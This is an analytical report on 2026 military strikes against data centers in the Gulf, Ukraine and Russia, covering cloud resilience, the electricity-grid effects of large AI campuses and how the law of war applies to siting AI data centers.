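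Sources disagree about when deliberate strikes on data centers began. Fortune (2026) described Iran's March strikes on Amazon as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict. But according to *Ruský Yandex hlásí po útoku ukrajinských dronů na jeho datacentrum výpadky služeb*, an article on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, Russia had been systematically attacking Ukrainian data centers since the autumn of 2025. Most other accounts date the start of the Russian campaign to September 2026.

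### How cloud companies plan to lose a building

Cloud companies rent computing power and storage to other businesses, so damage to one building can stop a bank, a bus company and a football club's website at once. To limit this, they group their data centers into regions and divide each region into availability zones. Each zone has its own power supply and network, so a fire or power cut in one should not stop the others. Amazon keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometers of each other. The Russian provider Yandex Cloud puts its zones about 300 kilometers apart.

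Customers decide how many zones to use. According to Yandex Cloud's *Availability zones*, virtual machines (software that behaves like a separate computer) and their disks each exist in a single zone, while storage buckets and networks do not depend on any one zone. A customer whose machines are all in one zone goes offline when that zone fails, but can avoid this by paying for duplicates in other zones.

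Distance between zones can also slow payments. Copying a payment record to a zone 300 kilometers away and getting an acknowledgment takes at least 3 milliseconds, which delays every payment if the database waits for the acknowledgment before confirming. In March 2026 Yandex Cloud (2026) opened a 40-megawatt zone close to an existing one, with a delay of under 1 millisecond. The short delay suits banks, but having the zones close together makes it easier for one disaster to hit both.

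The surviving zones also need room for the extra work. If a company has N equal zones, all running at a share u of their capacity, the others can take over from a lost zone only if:

u ≤ (N − 1) / N

A company with three zones can keep all its work running after losing one only if the zones are no more than two-thirds full. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* cites an industry estimate that customers occupy nearly 90 percent of Russia's cloud resources. At 90 percent, a company with three zones would have no machines for about 26 percent of its work after losing one zone, and for about 63 percent after losing two. These figures only illustrate the problem, because the estimate is for the whole country and a company can drop its least important work first.

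The arrangement depends on zones failing independently. Fires and power cuts usually affect one zone at a time, but an enemy can choose to attack several in the same week.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

In March, Iranian drones struck two facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, lists equipment damage, power interruptions and water damage from the fire-suppression systems, but mentions no deaths. Iran's Fars agency said the country had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site, while *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش*, from Iran's Mehr News, relays a TIME article that attributes the damage to a drone attack nearby.

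Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed, according to Fortune. The sites had hosted work for government, finance and logistics, DefenseScoop reported. Iran said it wanted to find out how far the sites supported the American military. Fortune noted that the armed forces run some of their work on AWS, but it is unconfirmed whether any of it ran in the Gulf. According to a Georgia Tech analysis, American military data must normally stay in the United States or on its bases, and moving it to Amazon's Gulf sites would need special authorization. A contractor told DefenseScoop that less sensitive data might have been there. The harm to civilians is much better documented than any harm to the American war effort.

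Amazon does not publish the addresses of its data centers, so outsiders cannot say precisely how many people lived near them. Bahrain has roughly 1.6 million people on less than 800 square kilometers. A strip of empty land a few kilometers wide would be hard to find there, and no site in the country is far from a town. Such a strip would not have kept the banks online, because their computing was in the data centers. A second strike hit Amazon's Bahrain site in late July, according to Goldman.

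Georgia Tech cites a report that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, also struck a data center of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah on 11 March in Tehran, a city of about nine million people.

### Two outcomes in Kyiv

On 23 September, a Russian attack damaged a data center that held network equipment for the internet provider UTELS in Kyiv, a city of about three million. Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* reports that the attack cut off internet access for about 100,000 households and disrupted the cloud service Fex.net. At 2.5 people per household, that would be about 250,000 people without internet access. Daily Sabah's *Drone hits data center of Russia's 'Google' in 1st for Ukraine war* calls the outages temporary but doesn't give their duration. Russia claimed that Ukrainian military intelligence had used the site, according to Morales's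 *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (2026).

The same day, Russia destroyed the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a web hosting company. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian version of a Scientific American article, reports that MiroHost's staff were in a shelter elsewhere and that only about one customer in 20 was affected. The company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia in case of an attack.

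Both companies lost equipment in Kyiv on the same day, but the harm differed because they provided different services and had prepared differently. A website can move to Poland in minutes if a copy is already there. Equipment that connects homes to the internet has to be in or near the city it serves, so UTELS could not have moved it to the countryside, though a duplicate set elsewhere in Kyiv might have helped.

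Russia's continued strikes in late September interrupted television broadcasts and internet access, according to Mehr News. Two torrent trackers with users in many countries went offline temporarily after attacks damaged the servers hosting them. Still, Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on Russian military technology, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia would have to strike a hundred sites continuously to be effective. Ukraine's networks belong to many small companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*, much of the country's digital infrastructure runs on Amazon's cloud and can move to other countries.

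TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that an attack on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district on 25 September killed at least three people and injured seven, including a child. It is unclear whether any of them were near a data center, so these deaths cannot count as evidence about siting.

### Sasovo and the outages across Russia

Sasovo is a town of fewer than 30,000 people in Ryazan Oblast, about 300 kilometers from Moscow. Yandex opened a data center there in 2014, on the grounds of the Sasta machine-tool plant. The site held tens of thousands of servers and two of the company's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, which Yandex used to train its language model, YandexGPT. Of the year's targets, it came closest to the kind of site Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, where AI is trained well outside a big city, but it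 was not surrounded by empty land.

Ukrainian drones hit the Yandex data center in Sasovo on 8 October. *Az ukránok megtámadták a Yandex egyik oroszországi adatközpontját* (2026), published by the Hungarian outlet 444, reported that a fire broke out, that Yandex shut down the whole site, and that the company said nobody was hurt. Early reports left open whether the drones were meant for the data center or for Sasta, which supplies Russia's defense industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. The data center was probably the target, since President Volodymyr Zelensky then described the strike as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure, and drones hit two more Yandex data centers within three days.

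After a reported drone strike on Yandex's data center at Sasovo, services failed far from the town. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* gives the first sign of trouble as 1:31 a.m., when Yandex Cloud reported power problems in the zone it runs there. At that stage public monitors showed no widespread failure of Yandex's main consumer services. The worst disruption came at about 4 p.m., when many parts of the Russian internet failed, especially in Moscow and St. Petersburg. Daily Sabah's list for that day includes the property site Cian, the websites of Russian Railways and the football club Spartak Moscow, and a state-owned bus company near Moscow that had to stop selling tickets online. Tom's Hardware adds several state media sites and corporate systems at T-Bank and the two big online retailers, Ozon and Wildberries.

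These outages can only partly be sorted by site. Drones hit Kaluga the day after Sasovo, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*, so the Kaluga strike cannot have caused the failures on 8 October. UNN's *An attack by Ukrainian drones shut down two of Yandex's data centers* describes a large outage at banks, railways, state media and shops after both strikes. Its list closely resembles the one for 8 October, so most of the outage probably started with Sasovo, and the damage at Kaluga may have prolonged it. Some of the failures may have had other causes, since one list for the afternoon of 8 October includes Google, which does not depend on Yandex's servers.

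Yandex said its core consumer services were unaffected, but users reported trouble with its mail, file storage, payments and online market. The monitoring service Detector404 received 58,268 complaints in a day. Both accounts could be true if the services slowed down or failed only for some people. The number of complaints doesn't reliably show how many people lost service, because most people never file one and some file several.

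Kaluga, a city of more than 300,000, has a Yandex site in an industrial park on its outskirts. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts the site's power at 63 megawatts and says the strike knocked several parts of the campus offline. Reports disagree about whether Kaluga or Sasovo is Yandex's largest site. Yandex reported partial damage and no injured employees. A strike on Vladimir, a city of about 350,000, followed on 11 October. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* counted it as the third attack on the company. The third supercomputer, Galushkin, was in Vladimir. Nobody has published a separate list of the services that failed because of the Vladimir strike.

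Three Yandex data centers, hundreds of kilometers apart, were out of action or damaged within four days. Yandex's fourth data center in Russia, in Mytishchi on the edge of Moscow, is not among the sites reported hit. That is weak evidence that the attackers chose to spare it, because Moscow has heavy air defenses.

Two sites were still switched off in mid-October. Mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026), from Armenia, reports delays and failures for thousands of businesses and households that relied on Yandex's cloud. It quotes the researcher Oleg Shakirov as saying that nobody really knew how much damage there was. Parts of the infrastructure were still recovering more than a week after the first strike. Sanctions make it hard for Russia to replace the lost equipment, especially the AI chips.

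Some of the harm crossed borders. *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, reports that users in Armenia, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Serbia complained about problems ordering taxis through Yandex's app. It doesn't give the number of complaints or link them to a particular data center. A Ukrainian outlet has some reason to exaggerate the effect, but the complaints are plausible because Yandex offers the same app in all five countries.

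### Balakovo and the VK site

On 14 October drones struck a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in Balakovo, an industrial city of roughly 180,000 in Saratov Oblast. The bank confirmed the attack and said its services were running normally, which is believable because an unfinished data center has no customers yet. LB.ua lists problems at Sberbank and its chatbot, GigaChat, during October but does not connect them to the Balakovo strike.

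Four days later VK, which runs Russia's biggest social network, confirmed an attack on its data center in Leningrad Oblast, the region around St. Petersburg. VK said its services stayed up, while users on Downdetector, a site that collects outage reports, reported disruptions to the network and related platforms. Companies have reason to play down damage in wartime, but people can also report problems because they have just read about a strike.

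TechRadar's survey adds a Federal Tax Service site and names six regions. Five of them match the Yandex, Sberbank and VK sites, so by elimination the tax service site was in Nizhny Novgorod. LB.ua also counts six sites, but includes only those belonging to Yandex, VK and Sberbank, which together own 12 large ones. Both articles appeared on 13 November and date the strikes to October.

### Data that nobody could restore

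Some customers never got their data back. On 15 September, six months after the strikes in the Gulf, Amazon said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that existed only at the damaged locations. Mint takes these locations to be two facilities, but Mehr News uses a Persian word that can mean an area or a zone. A zone may contain several data centers, so the loss could extend beyond two buildings. Amazon added that most customers had resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach.

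Yandex said in November that it had restored 97.16 percent of customer data but could not restore the other 2.84 percent, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on its platform. TechRadar treats these as shares of the data that the strikes affected, while Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* treats them as shares of all customer data, which would be a much bigger loss. Yandex has not said how many customers lost data or which sites had held it. Even a small overall loss could include the only copy of a small firm's accounts.

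Yandex said that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. That statement shifts some of the blame from the company to its customers, but it fits what happened at MiroHost and Amazon. DW reports that an accidental fire in Strasbourg in March 2021 also took down more than 3.6 million websites, and that many customers permanently lost their data because their backups were in the same building.

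Customers share responsibility with the cloud company for setting up backups, and some fail to make them because they do not know about the tools or cannot configure them, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Data Retrievability and Backup Arrangements* (2022). Yandex has since switched backups on by default for new virtual machines, though customers can turn them off. It has also opened another zone at an undisclosed location.

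A backup also has to be somewhere the attacker is unlikely to reach. Ukrainian companies could store theirs in the European Union, but Russian rules limit storing data abroad. By November some Russian businesses were looking for space in Kazakhstan and Belarus. TechRadar reports that Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of unused data-center capacity. President Vladimir Putin ordered private data centers to set aside a tenth of their capacity, which the government can claim at 24 hours' notice for Russian information services.

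Work that does not depend on stored records is the easiest to move. A shop that has lost its order history cannot restart on any rented server the way a bot can. The internet company Cloudflare found that much of the bot traffic had moved to other hosts after the October strikes, according to Tom's Hardware, although commentators claimed that Russia's automated propaganda accounts had gone quiet.

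### What distance protected

The table describes each site's surroundings and what civilians lost. "None known" means that no deaths or injuries appear in accounts of the strike. That is weaker evidence than a company's statement that nobody was hurt. Such statements exist only for Sasovo and for the staff at Kaluga.

| Site and date | Surroundings | People hurt | Services lost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
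| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain, March | Exact locations not public | None known | Banking, payments, delivery apps, business software | Some data still missing in September |
| UTELS and MiroHost, Kyiv, 23 September | City of about 3 million | None known; MiroHost staff in shelter | Internet for about 100,000 households; 1 in 20 MiroHost customers | Temporary for households |
| Yandex, Sasovo, 8 October | Town of under 30,000 | None | Ticket sales, shopping, banking, news sites | More than a week in part |
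| Yandex, Kaluga, 9 October | City of over 300,000 | No staff hurt | Overlap with Sasovo | More than a week in part |
| Yandex, Vladimir, 11 October | City of about 350,000 | None known | Overlap with Sasovo | More than a week in part |
| Sberbank, Balakovo, 14 October | City of about 180,000 | None known | None, according to the bank | None |
| VK, Leningrad Oblast, 18 October | Region around St. Petersburg | None known | Disputed | Not known |

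These cases cannot show that remote siting saves lives, because no one is known to have died in the strikes on data centers in and near cities either. Few people work in a data center, and the explosives formula gives a distance of 82 meters for a 50-kilogram warhead, which is less than the width of many data-center sites.

The cases cannot show that city sites are safe either. The table covers nine strikes, counting Kyiv as one and Amazon's as three. If each strike had the same independent chance p of killing someone, the probability that nobody died in any of them would be (1 − p)⁹, which stays above 5 percent as long as p is below about 28 percent. So even if nobody died in the nine strikes, that would be compatible with as many as one strike in four killing someone. Larger missiles, or drones that miss, could easily do more harm in a suburb than in a field.

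The evidence is clearer on lost services. Sasovo is far from Moscow, but some people in Moscow still could not buy bus tickets after its data center was struck. The harm depended on whether the site had customers, whether those customers had copies elsewhere, and whether other data centers had room for them. A government that moved its ordinary cloud computing into a few very large remote campuses could make this harm worse, because each strike would take out more services at once.

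### What a campus that only trained AI would have lost

Yandex's supercomputers shared a site with its cloud. If they had stood alone in Sasovo, a strike on them would have set back Russian AI development without disrupting the railway website or bus ticketing. Balakovo is roughly comparable to such a site because it had no customers, though it also had no computing.

A strike on a campus used only to train models would waste the electricity and chip time spent since the last saved copy, but it would not erase a hospital's records. The service losses in October are therefore a poor guide to those a rival would cause by striking a training campus under MAIM, and may greatly overstate them.

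The number of such campuses is unknown. At some sites, such as New Carlisle, a single developer's AI work probably takes up most of the capacity. But operators of the largest campuses do not seem to have published how they divide their chips among training, answering users and computing for other customers. The division can also change, so a campus used mostly for training in spring may be serving millions of chatbot users by autumn.

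Losing a campus that serves users would cause real service harm, though of a different kind from Sasovo's. The extent would again depend on spare capacity. Colossus 2, in Memphis, is 15 times the size of Kaluga and has about 6 percent of the total power of the AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks. Other data centers could absorb much of its work, but its owner cannot simply borrow chips from competitors, and a single campus may hold a large part of one company's computing capacity. Customers would probably face slower answers, tighter limits or a temporary switch to another company's model. Conversations and files stored only at the lost site would be gone, as at Yandex.

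Fortune reports that the American armed forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence, choose targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. Students and programmers use the same model. Whether a campus is a lawful target, and what civilians would lose if it were destroyed, depends partly on which buildings handle which requests, and nobody outside the companies and the Pentagon knows that.

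## Electricity shared by AI campuses and nearby towns

Most campuses buy power from the public grid, so the lines, substations and power plants that serve them also serve homes, some hundreds of kilometers away. MAIM's escalation ladder includes attacks on the power plants that supply data centers, so moving a campus to a sparsely populated area does not by itself protect these homes from losing power.

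Losing electricity can be deadlier than a strike on a building with few people in it. In February 2021, a winter storm froze power plants and gas wells in Texas, and the grid operator cut off millions of homes, some for days, to prevent a total collapse. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm and the outages, most of them from cold. No one is known to have died in the 2026 strikes on data centers. A short outage in mild weather would do far less harm, but civilian safety still depends on a campus's power supply as well as its distance from homes.

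### Three ways to power a campus

A campus can take all its power from the grid, combine its own plant with a grid connection, or run on its own plant without a grid connection, which engineers call islanding. The table gives an American example of each and shows who else would lose electricity. The figures for New Carlisle and Abilene are Epoch AI's estimates of IT power.

| Supply | Example | If the campus stops | If a power plant stops |
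|---|---|---|---|
| Grid only | New Carlisle, Indiana: 1,037 MW | Nobody, if operators absorb the change | Usually nobody; in a shortage, customers across the region |
| Own plant and grid link | Abilene, Texas: 824 MW, with a gas plant of about 360 MW | Nobody, if operators absorb the change | Usually nobody; in a shortage, customers across the region, because the campus draws more from the grid |
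| Islanded | GW Ranch, Texas: 5,000 MW planned | Nobody | Only the campus |

Amazon's New Carlisle campus buys its electricity from a utility, Indiana Michigan Power, and no single plant feeds it. The utility belongs to PJM Interconnection, which coordinates the grid in 13 states with 67 million people. When one plant fails, others in the region raise their output, and usually no customer notices. This requires spare capacity, and The Business Times reports in *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* that the region is about 6.8 gigawatts short. If supply fell below demand, operators would have to choose whom to cut off. According to Infobae's *El mayor operador eléctrico de Estados Unidos propuso reducir a un año* (2026), PJM set out a framework in August under which new large users that bring no power of their own could lose electricity before households do.

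The campus in Abilene has its own gas plant but also draws on the Texas grid. If the plant stopped, the campus could take another 360 megawatts from the grid. An average American household uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so Abilene's roughly 50,000 homes use about 60 megawatts, a sixth of that amount. Households would lose power only if the grid could not meet the extra demand. Developments Today's *Flexible demand is becoming a grid resource* reports that Texas has tried to protect them by requiring users of 75 megawatts or more that connect from 2026 to accept cuts when the operator is cutting off ordinary customers. The first buildings at Abilene opened in 2025, before that rule's start date.

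A campus can also connect at an existing power plant. Some developers want to do this, according to *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), a May alert to grid companies from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the reliability standards for the American grid. Such a plant may have supplied homes for decades, so losing it would hurt residents too.

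GW Ranch, which Pacifico Energy plans to build in Pecos County, West Texas, would have no grid connection, so nobody else would lose electricity if its gas plants failed. The separation has limits, because the plants would burn gas from pipelines that may also supply heating and other power plants. An owner might also connect to the grid later to sell spare power. Running without the grid is expensive because the campus has no outside backup. Pacifico obtained a permit for about 7,650 megawatts of gas generation, 50 percent more than the campus would use.

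### What happened in Virginia in July 2024

A grid's generators have to produce as much electricity as its customers use, second by second. When a large customer disconnects, the generators briefly produce too much and speed up, which raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises nearby because the lines are carrying less power. Large swings in frequency or voltage can damage equipment or cause generators and other customers to disconnect.

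NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how about 1,500 megawatts of data-center demand disappeared within a minute and a half. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Switches at both ends of the line disconnected it and then tried to reconnect it three times, in case the fault was temporary. The damage was permanent, so the line faulted six times in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted 66 milliseconds or less but cut the voltage in the area to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

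The data centers' own control systems disconnected them from the grid, and the utility's equipment worked properly. A data center keeps batteries that take over instantly when the voltage drops, and in many designs the load returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some operators also use a control that moves the whole site to backup power if it counts three disturbances within a minute, and the site stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. The first three voltage drops came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid and stayed off for hours. The lost demand was spread over 60 connection points and 25 substations, according to *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Willkie.

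The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7 percent above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. NERC judged that neither change had threatened the grid, and its review mentions no households losing power. It warned, however, that a larger loss of demand might threaten the grid, and that demand returning too quickly could also cause problems.

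The review's recommendations were mostly for grid operators and planners. They included obtaining computer models of how large users respond to disturbances, studying how much demand a fault could remove, and accounting for that loss when setting switches to reconnect a line. Operators and planners were also advised to agree with data centers on how fast the centers should reconnect. The review left open whether data centers should have to follow reliability standards.

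The 2024 event in Virginia is mildly reassuring for remote siting. New Carlisle uses less power than the demand the grid lost then, so a strike that disabled it would probably not black out homes by itself. But the Virginia data centers were intact and their backup systems worked, whereas a strike might also damage the substation beside a campus and cut power to any town that relied on it.

### A larger repeat and the rules that followed

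A similar loss occurred on 17 February 2025, when a fault in the same part of Virginia cut data-center demand by about 1,500 megawatts by PJM's count, or 1,800 megawatts according to NERC figures reported by Utility Dive. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, counts 26 documented losses of large loads in Texas over two years.

The biggest incident came on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, data centers using 2,970 megawatts switched to their own generators. The voltage rose, causing a second group using 1,099 megawatts to switch as well. Total demand across PJM's region fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, or nearly 4 percent. Operators brought the region back within its permitted balance in nine minutes, within the 30 that the standard allows.

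The second group matters for civilians because it shows that one loss of demand can cause another. If a missile disabled a campus in a cluster, undamaged data centers nearby might disconnect too, and the grid would have to absorb a much larger drop in demand. An isolated campus has fewer data centers nearby that could disconnect in this way.

Regulators have spent two years trying to make data centers stay connected to the grid through brief disturbances, which engineers call riding through. In September 2025 NERC sent the industry recommendations. Based on the responses, SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that grid models could not predict what would happen in a disturbance for 77 percent of the 33,282 megawatts of data-center demand NERC assessed. NERC (2026) announced a second incident review in January 2026, this time of cryptocurrency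 mines.

The May 2026 alert went further, listing seven "essential actions", including testing a site before it opens and installing devices to record what it does during a fault. Under the alert, planners should also ask how a campus will use its own generators and whether it will train AI models or serve users. They should consider studying a site again if its owner converts it from, say, storing data to training AI. NERC can't penalize a company for ignoring the alert, though companies had to report what they had done.

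On 16 July, six days before the record loss in Virginia, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, made the voluntary schedule mandatory. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) required NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the October draft covered sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC filed its proposal in November. PJM expects the minimum requirements for riding through disturbances to come in a later set of standards, in 2027.

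PJM has asked FERC for its own, earlier requirements. Its proposal, filed on 16 November (PJM, 2026), would require new sites of 50 megawatts or more to ride through grid disturbances from January 2027 and give existing ones at least a year to comply. The Texas grid operator has started to impose similar rules, according to *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers* (Bell, 2026). The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, has objected to guidance that singles out one industry.

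These rules could stop undamaged data centers around a destroyed campus from disconnecting too, which would make a strike on one site easier for the grid to absorb.

### Weaker grids, but more private power plants

Frequency is nearly the same across a whole interconnected grid, so a loss of 1,000 megawatts has about the same effect on it whether the campus is in a desert or a suburb. Voltage depends much more on local conditions. Engineers estimate the change with a simple ratio:

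ΔV / V ≈ ΔQ / S

Here ΔV / V is the fractional change in voltage, and S is the grid's strength at that point, measured by the power that would flow into a short circuit there. ΔQ is the change in reactive power, which maintains electric and magnetic fields in equipment but does no useful work. A campus drawing 1,000 megawatts might also draw about 330 megavars of reactive power. If that demand vanished, the voltage would rise by about 1.6 percent at a point with a strength of 20,000 megavolt-amperes. At a remote point with a strength of 4,000, it would rise by about 8 percent, slightly more than the rise in Virginia in 2024.

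These numbers are illustrative and leave out automatic voltage controls. A utility would also normally strengthen a weak line before connecting such a large customer, and in its May alert NERC asks planners to check the strength of their systems for this reason. But SAN reports that Utah has approved a 40,000-acre campus that would need 9 gigawatts, more than twice what the whole state typically uses. If a campus that large relied on the state's grid, its power problems would affect customers across the state.

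Developers of remote campuses have a strong reason to build their own power plants, because local lines often can't carry enough power and new ones take years. Developers sometimes do the same in cities, as SpaceXAI did with its turbines for Colossus 2 in Memphis, so remoteness is only one cause. Regulation may strengthen the trend. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes six regional grid operators' proposals, which differ on whether a large project must bring its own supply.

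A power plant built for a remote campus may also supply other customers. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will rely on three gas plants with a combined capacity of about 2,260 megawatts, two of them in the same rural parish as the campus. The utility Entergy will own the plants and connect them to the grid that serves its other customers. If those customers come to rely on this power, disabling the plants to stop Hyperion could cause shortages in towns far from the campus.

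### When distance protects households

Remote siting most clearly reduces the harm to civilians from power cuts when a campus runs on a power plant with no other customers. A rival could then stop the project by attacking the plant without cutting power to any homes. But the objection to remote sites also applies to the plant, which would be easier to attack.

A remote campus that takes all its power from a strong grid is not much worse for households than one in a suburb. No single plant keeps it running, so a rival would gain little by disabling one. Grid operators should be able to manage the sudden loss of the campus if it is no larger than the losses that operators in Virginia have handled.

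Building an AI campus far from cities can spread the harm from an attack if the campus relies on a few large power plants that also supply a thinly populated region. The campus makes those plants worth attacking, and losing them could cut power to homes far outside any strip of empty land around the campus. A suburban campus fed by dozens of plants could leave its region's electricity supply safer, even though a missile that missed the campus would endanger more people.

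A government could deal with this by regulating a campus's grid connection as well as its location. It could require a campus with its own plant to reduce its computing when the plant fails, so that it doesn't take the missing power from its neighbors. PJM's November plan includes a service for data centers that can cut their use when the grid needs it, according to Infobae. Where a campus uses a plant that already supplies a town, the utility would also need enough spare generation, and lines to deliver it, to keep the town running without that plant.

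## What the law of war says about separating targets from civilians

Under the law of war, governments must try to keep military targets out of densely populated areas. This is the closest the law comes to requiring remote siting, but the duty covers only military targets, and many large AI data centers probably do not qualify. States also disagree about whether an attacker must consider lost services and deleted data, which were most of what civilians lost in the strikes of 2026.

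### The rules in the treaty

The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. China, Russia and Ukraine are among them. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. All three must still follow customary law, the rules that states generally observe because they consider them binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the main rules on targets, proportionality and precautions customary, and the Pentagon's law of war manual contains versions of them. The treaty applies only between its parties, so customary law would govern a war between the United States and China.

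Article 52 limits attacks to military objectives. To qualify, an object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. "Use" means what the object does now, and "purpose" means what the enemy intends to do with it. An object that doesn't meet both conditions is civilian. If there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilians is being used for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

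The proportionality rule in Article 51 prohibits attacking even a military objective if the attacker expects civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule sets no ratio, so two honest commanders could reach different answers about the same building.

Under Article 57 the attacker must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and give a warning if circumstances permit. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. A state that could set back an enemy's military AI program equally well by hitting a campus in a suburb or one in a desert would have to hit the one in the desert. Remote siting can therefore make a campus the legally preferred target as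 well as the easier one to strike.

Article 58 requires defenders, "to the maximum extent feasible", to try to move civilians away from military objectives, to "avoid locating military objectives within or near densely populated areas", and to take other necessary precautions. It gives no distance or population limit. It also refers only to parties to a conflict, although nobody can move a data center once a war has started. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty advises governments to think about permanent sites in peacetime, such as by not building a barracks in the middle of a town.

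Article 51 also forbids using the presence of civilians to shield a military objective. A government that builds a military data center in a city because the power is cheap there has not broken this ban, though it may have broken the duty in Article 58. Even if the defender violates these rules, the attacker still has its own duties to civilians.

### Three kinds of AI data center

If a frontier training site has no proven military use, the case for striking it under MAIM would rest on the "purpose" test, because a rival would be acting on what the AI might later be able to do. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a July 2026 primer, explains that the attacker needs evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object for military ends. Worst-case assumptions and the mere possibility of converting the object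 are not enough. The primer's example is a Russian online retailer's warehouses, which Ukrainian drones struck that month. Electronic parts that could go into drones do not make a warehouse a target until someone commits them to military production. Chips that could one day design weapons seem to be in much the same position. On this reading, many of the strikes that MAIM relies on would be unlawful attacks on civilian objects, however far the site was from a city.

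A data center's status as a target could change without outsiders noticing. The Intercept (2026) asked whether Amazon's Indiana campus, which helped train Anthropic's Claude, had become a target after American forces reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, said that past training is not enough, but that the campus could be targetable if it were currently training a model the military uses, for example to improve how it classifies objects. A developer could start and finish such work within weeks.

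The United States interprets the definition of a military objective more broadly than most states do, including objects that support an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, such as oil exports that fund a war. An American government might extend this interpretation to a commercial AI campus that supports an enemy's economy, but it would then have little basis to object if a rival applied the same interpretation to campuses in Texas.

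Moving a purely commercial training site to the desert could also weaken its owner's legal position. If the government justified the move by citing the duty to keep military objectives away from crowds, a rival could quote this as an admission that the site was a military objective. The admission would not settle the matter, because the two tests in Article 52 depend on what the site does. Even so, the government would do better to cite the general duty to protect civilians, or ordinary planning reasons. Putting the site on an army base, as Schmidt expects, would be legally riskier. Moffet and Travers suggest in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that a data center inside a secure military area may be a military objective because of its location.

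A cloud site with military customers is harder to classify. Lawyers often call it dual-use, but the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) notes that the law has no such category. An object is either a military objective or a civilian one. On the prevailing view, military use of part of a building makes the whole building a target, however many civilians also depend on it. On a campus of separate buildings, only those in military use become targets. A developer that kept military work in one building out of eight would leave the other seven protected, at least in law.

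An attacker would struggle to find out which building that was. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that cloud companies do not list their clients or say where each one's work runs, and that they can shift it between sites. Legally, this uncertainty favors the civilian owner, but a frightened government might treat every site of a company with a defense contract as suspect.

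Kalpouzos considers a data center used solely or primarily for military work targetable, and building it in a remote place would meet the defender's duty. In practice, though, Microsoft runs the cloud regions it reserves for the Pentagon from data centers in Des Moines and Northern Virginia, according to The Intercept. The law requires only what is "feasible," so a government can weigh military needs such as short network delays. That is a weak excuse for a new site in a country with as much empty land as the United States, though it would be a fair one for Bahrain.

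Adding a reactor to a military campus would raise a further problem under Article 56 of the treaty, which generally protects nuclear power stations, and military objectives near them, from attacks that may release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. Governments must also try not to put military objectives near such stations. A reactor loses this protection if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A reactor built to power an army's AI might meet the first condition. States outside the treaty have only a looser customary duty of "particular care".

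### Separating the computing as well as the buildings

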